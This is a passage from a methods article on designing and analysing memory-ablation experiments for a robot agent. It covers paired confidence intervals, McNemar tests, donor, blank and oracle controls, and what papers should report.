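| Oracle (the robot is told the right drawer) | 328 | 82% |

### Splitting the 26 points

An ordinary ablation would compare 74% with 48% and report that memory adds 26 points. The two conditions in between split this difference into three steps:

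74 − 48 = (74 − 73) + (73 − 59) + (59 − 48) = 1 + 14 + 11.

The steps would add up to 26 whatever the middle scores were, because each middle score is added once and subtracted once. The sum is therefore no evidence that the steps measure what their labels suggest. Whether they do depends on what the researchers changed at each step.

Putting the robot's own memory back lowered its success rate by 1 point, turning 10 successes into failures and 6 failures into successes. The 90% interval for this drop is −0.6 to +2.6 points. If the researchers had chosen a margin of 3 points in advance, the procedure would pass an equivalence test.

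The 14 points are the effect of replacing the robot's own memory with a donor memory from another episode. The donor memory should be compared with the reinstalled memory, because both went through the same installation. Comparing it with the intact memory would give 15 points and wrongly attribute the 1 point lost to installation to the memory's content.

### An interval for the 14 points

Both conditions used the same 400 episodes, so each episode falls into one of four groups.

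| | Success with donor | Failure with donor |
|---|---|---|
| **Success with own memory reinstalled** | 220 | 72 |
| **Failure with own memory reinstalled** | 16 | 92 |

The donor caused *b* = 72 losses and *c* = 16 gains in *n* = 400 episodes. The estimated effect and its standard error are

*D* = (*b* − *c*)/*n* = 56/400 = 0.14

SE = (1/*n*) √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) = (1/400) √(88 − 7.84) ≈ 0.0224.

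The 95% interval is *D* ± 1.96 × SE, or 14 ± 4.4 points, which runs from 9.6 to 18.4. The formula for SE comes from scoring each loss as +1, each gain as −1 and every other episode as 0. The average score is 0.14 and the average squared score is 88/400 = 0.22, so the variance is 0.22 − 0.14² ≈ 0.20. Dividing this by 400 and taking the square root gives the standard error.

A reader with only the two percentages would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of episodes. This would widen the interval to 14 ± 6.5 points, and matching the paired precision would take nearly 900 episodes per condition. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two systems answer the same questions, because the same questions tend to be hard for both.

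The simple formula is less reliable in small experiments. *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for statisticians, warns that the formula's intervals miss the true value too often. In the guide's example, 46 patients try both a drug and a placebo; 15 respond only to the drug and 6 only to the placebo. The simple formula puts the lower limit of the drug's benefit at 0.9 percentage points, while two better methods put it at 0.04 and −0.2. The last interval includes zero, so whether the result counts as significant depends on the formula.

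*Equivalence Test and Confidence Interval for the Difference in Proportions* (Tango, 1998) gives one of the better methods. For the robot, it produces an interval of 9.7 to 18.5 points, so the choice of method makes no practical difference here. Tango's method also works when no outcomes flip. If reinstallation had reproduced all 400 outcomes, the simple formula would have given an interval of zero width, while Tango's would have given about ±1 point.

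Papers often also report a *p* value from McNemar's test, which compares losses with gains. Every version of the test gives a tiny value for 72 against 16, but the choice of version matters when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give an example with seven changes in one direction and one in the other. The exact test gives 0.070 and the "mid-*p*" version gives 0.039. They recommend the mid-*p* version because the exact test is too conservative and misses real effects.

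### Episodes that are not independent

All these formulas assume independent episodes. If the 400 episodes came from 40 kitchens, ten from each, a donor might fail repeatedly in the same kitchen for the same reason. With a correlation of 0.1 between the differences within a kitchen, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, and the interval widens to 14 ± 6 points. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

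Running each episode several times also improves precision, but only up to a point. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model's varying answers to the same question. Averaging repeated runs reduces only the second kind, which Wang finds is usually the larger when comparing two models. On a set of 164 programming problems, the difference needed for significance falls from about 11 points to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

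Suppose that three-quarters of the variance of 0.20 in the robot experiment comes from chance within an episode. Five runs of each episode would then narrow the interval to 14 ± 2.8 points. Even unlimited runs would only narrow it to ±2.2 points, because the researchers would still be testing the same 400 episodes. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to treat the five runs of each episode as 2,000 independent episodes.

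### Does the drawer number account for the 14 points?

The donor's memory differs from the robot's own in lighting and route as well as in the drawer. But about a quarter of independently drawn donor memories contain the right drawer by chance, and the researchers can use these as a comparison without running new trials.

| Donor's drawer | Episodes | Success with own memory | Success with donor | Loss |
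|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 73% | 70% | 3.0 points |
| Wrong | 300 | 73% | 55.3% | 17.7 points |

The difference between the two losses is 14.7 points. If the right-drawer donors caused 8 losses and 5 gains, and the wrong-drawer donors caused the other 64 losses and 11 gains, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 23 points. So the drawer accounts for much of the effect, though the estimate is imprecise because there were only 100 right-drawer donors.

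The 17.7 points still combine the loss of the right drawer number with any harm from a wrong one. The retrained network, which has no memory, scores 60%, about the same as this robot does with donors. That is some evidence that wrong numbers do little harm, but the retrained network is a different network, and the similarity could be a coincidence.

### What the 11 points contain

It is tempting to call the remaining 11 points the value of capacity, since the donor condition uses the memory system and the blank condition doesn't. However, both conditions use the same trained network with the same number of parameters. Several other things changed:

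- With a donor, the network searches the bank and processes what it finds. With a blank memory, it skips the search and acts sooner.
- The zeros may disrupt layers that have nothing to do with memory.
- A donor may carry useful general information, such as how this type of cabinet opens.
- A donor may name the wrong drawer, which lowers its score and makes the difference smaller.

The 11 points are a net effect. If false drawer numbers lower the robot's score by 5 points, the other changes must raise it by 16. The interval is also wide, from 5.7 to 16.3 points, based on 84 losses and 40 gains when blank memory replaces the donor.

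To narrow this down, the researchers could first run the search as usual but deliver zeros at the end. If the score stayed at 48%, skipping the search would not explain the low score. They could then deliver the average of many stored memories instead of zeros. If this raised the score to 58%, most of the 11 points would come from the disruptive effect of zeros. Even then, the size of each part could vary, because content and capacity can interact.

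### The retrained network

The intact robot scores 14 points more than the retrained network, and replacing the content of its memory happens to lower its score by the same amount. Either difference could change without the other. If the retrained network had scored 73%, there would be little reason to build the memory into the next robot, whereas a score of 45% would make the case for it much stronger. In both cases, replacing the content would still lower the intact robot's score by 14 points.

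The 12-point gap between the retrained network and the blank condition shows how much better a network does when it has learned to manage without memory than when it loses its memory after training, so it is not a measure of capacity.

Comparing against a retrained network also adds error that more episodes can't reduce, because another training run would have produced a different network. *Staged Semantic Distillation* trained its control with swapped histories three times, and one score varied by 2.3 points across the runs. Their average on that score was only 1.6 points from that of a model retrained without the histories, so a single run could have been misleading. The paper also tested these control models on swapped histories, so their scores don't show how much the original model would lose if its history were swapped.

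### If the donor had scored differently

Only the donor's score changes in the next table. The last column gives benefit recovery, the donor's gain over a blank memory as a share of the 26 points.

| Donor score | Own memory minus donor | Donor minus blank | Benefit recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 1 point | 24 points | 92% |
| 59% | 14 points | 11 points | 42% |
| 40% | 33 points | −8 points | −31% |

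The video models that Tiwari and colleagues tested cover a similar range, from nearly full recovery in DINO-WM to slightly below zero in SAM 2.

If the robot scores 72% with a donor's record, its own record matters little. If the swap caused 12 losses and 8 gains, the interval for the effect would run from −1.2 to +3.2 points, so having its own record would add about 3 points at most. The robot still needs some memory, since it scores only 48% with a blank one, but a better search for the right record would hardly help it. Before accepting this, the researchers should check that the donor's record was installed, since a failed installation would leave the robot with its own memory, and that the donors' records name the right drawer only a quarter of the time. In the original task, where the drawers are fully shut, a score of 72% with a donor's record would itself prove a leak.

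With a donor score of 40%, the calculated value of the content is 33 points, more than the entire benefit of having a memory. The robot does worse with the donor memory than with none, so the donor memory is probably misleading it. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a study of how agents use conflicting memories, tests misleading memories separately, with plausible but wrong guidance in one condition and a memory from another task on the same website in another. It finds that conflicting memories do harm when an agent adopts them and doesn't recover. The outdated drawer records in ChainBench did this kind of harm. In 204 trials, Luo and colleagues found that the rate of correct decisions was 47 points lower with these records than with no memory.

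The researchers can test whether the robot is following the donor history by recording how often it opens the drawer named in that history. If the rate is well above 25%, the robot is following it, and the researchers need a substitute history that names no drawer.

### When a control fails

Suppose the robot scores only 62% after the researchers reinstall its own memory, and the other scores don't change. The effect of the content now appears to be 15 points if they compare the donor memory with the intact one, and 3 points if they compare it with the reinstalled one. Neither estimate can be trusted. If installation garbles some of the stored drawer numbers, the reinstalled memory is already a partial placebo, and 3 points is too low. Subtracting the 12 points lost to installation from the 15 gives the same 3 points, so the researchers have to repair the procedure and run the experiment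 again.

The oracle matters most when memory seems to do nothing. Another robot might score 50% with its own memory, 49% with a donor memory and 48% with a blank one. If it also scores 50% when told the right drawer, something else is limiting it, perhaps a weak grip, and the experiment can't show whether its memory holds anything useful. If it scores 82% when told, knowing the drawer adds over 30 points, and its memory isn't supplying that knowledge in a form the robot uses.

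In 138 ChainBench trials, Luo and colleagues found that searching all the records gave 0.7 points fewer correct decisions than having no memory, with an interval from −12.3 to +10.9. Supplying the correct record gave 44.2 points more than searching.

An oracle can also be faulty. If a robot scores 74% with its own memory but 50% when given the answer, it probably isn't receiving the answer.

### From result to claim

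| Result | What the researchers can claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Intact 74%, reinstalled 73%, donor 59%, blank 48% | This robot loses about 14 points when another episode's memory replaces its own | What causes the other 11 points |
| As above, but donor 72%, with delivery confirmed | Most of the benefit doesn't depend on having the right record | Why other memories work |
| As above, but donor 40%, and the robot often opens the donor's drawer | The memory's content affects the robot's choice | How well it would do with no information |
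| As above, but reinstalled 62% | The installation harms performance | What the content is worth |
| As above, but retrained network 73% | This robot relies on its memory, but one built without memory can do about as well | Whether that holds on harder tasks |
| Intact, donor and blank near 50%, oracle 82% | The robot gains little from this memory on a task where it could gain a lot | Whether writing, search or use has failed |
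| Intact, donor, blank and oracle all near 50% | Nothing about the memory | Whether it would help on a better task |
| Blank clearly above intact | This memory lowers success | Whether its content or its processing does the harm |
| Intact 10 points above blank, interval −7 to +26 | Nothing yet | Whether the memory helps at all |

The last two rows resemble real results from Luo and colleagues. A robot with an added memory module succeeded in 10.2% of 500 trials, compared with 18.4% when its memory bank was empty. The 95% interval for the harm is 4.0 to 12.6 points, so the memory did lower success, but the researchers couldn't claim that the harm exceeded their 5-point threshold. In another test, success fell from 65.3% to 55.6% when memory reads were blocked. With only 72 trials, the 90% interval runs from a loss of about 26 points to a gain of about 7, and they call the result unresolved.

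### What a paper should report

A reader can judge a memory ablation if the paper gives the following:

- Where and when the researchers changed the memory, and what they kept the same.
- How they made each substitute, with an example, and which properties they didn't match.
- The number of losses and gains for each comparison, along with the success rates. Anyone can then calculate the paired interval.
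- The number of episodes, of independent groups such as kitchens, of repeated runs and of separately trained networks.
- The results of an exact repeat and of reinstalling the system's own memory.
- How often the real memory returned something relevant, and how often the substitute reached the network.
- The score expected from guessing and the score with an oracle.
- The parameters, computation, text length and time in each condition, as well as the order of the runs and the number that crashed or timed out.
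- Which comparisons, margins and exclusions the researchers chose before seeing the results, and what they changed afterwards. Luo and colleagues had registered a validity check that always came to 22/23, and so failed, because it counted reads with no history to replace. They corrected it after collecting the data, said so, and kept the original verdict of "invalid" on record.
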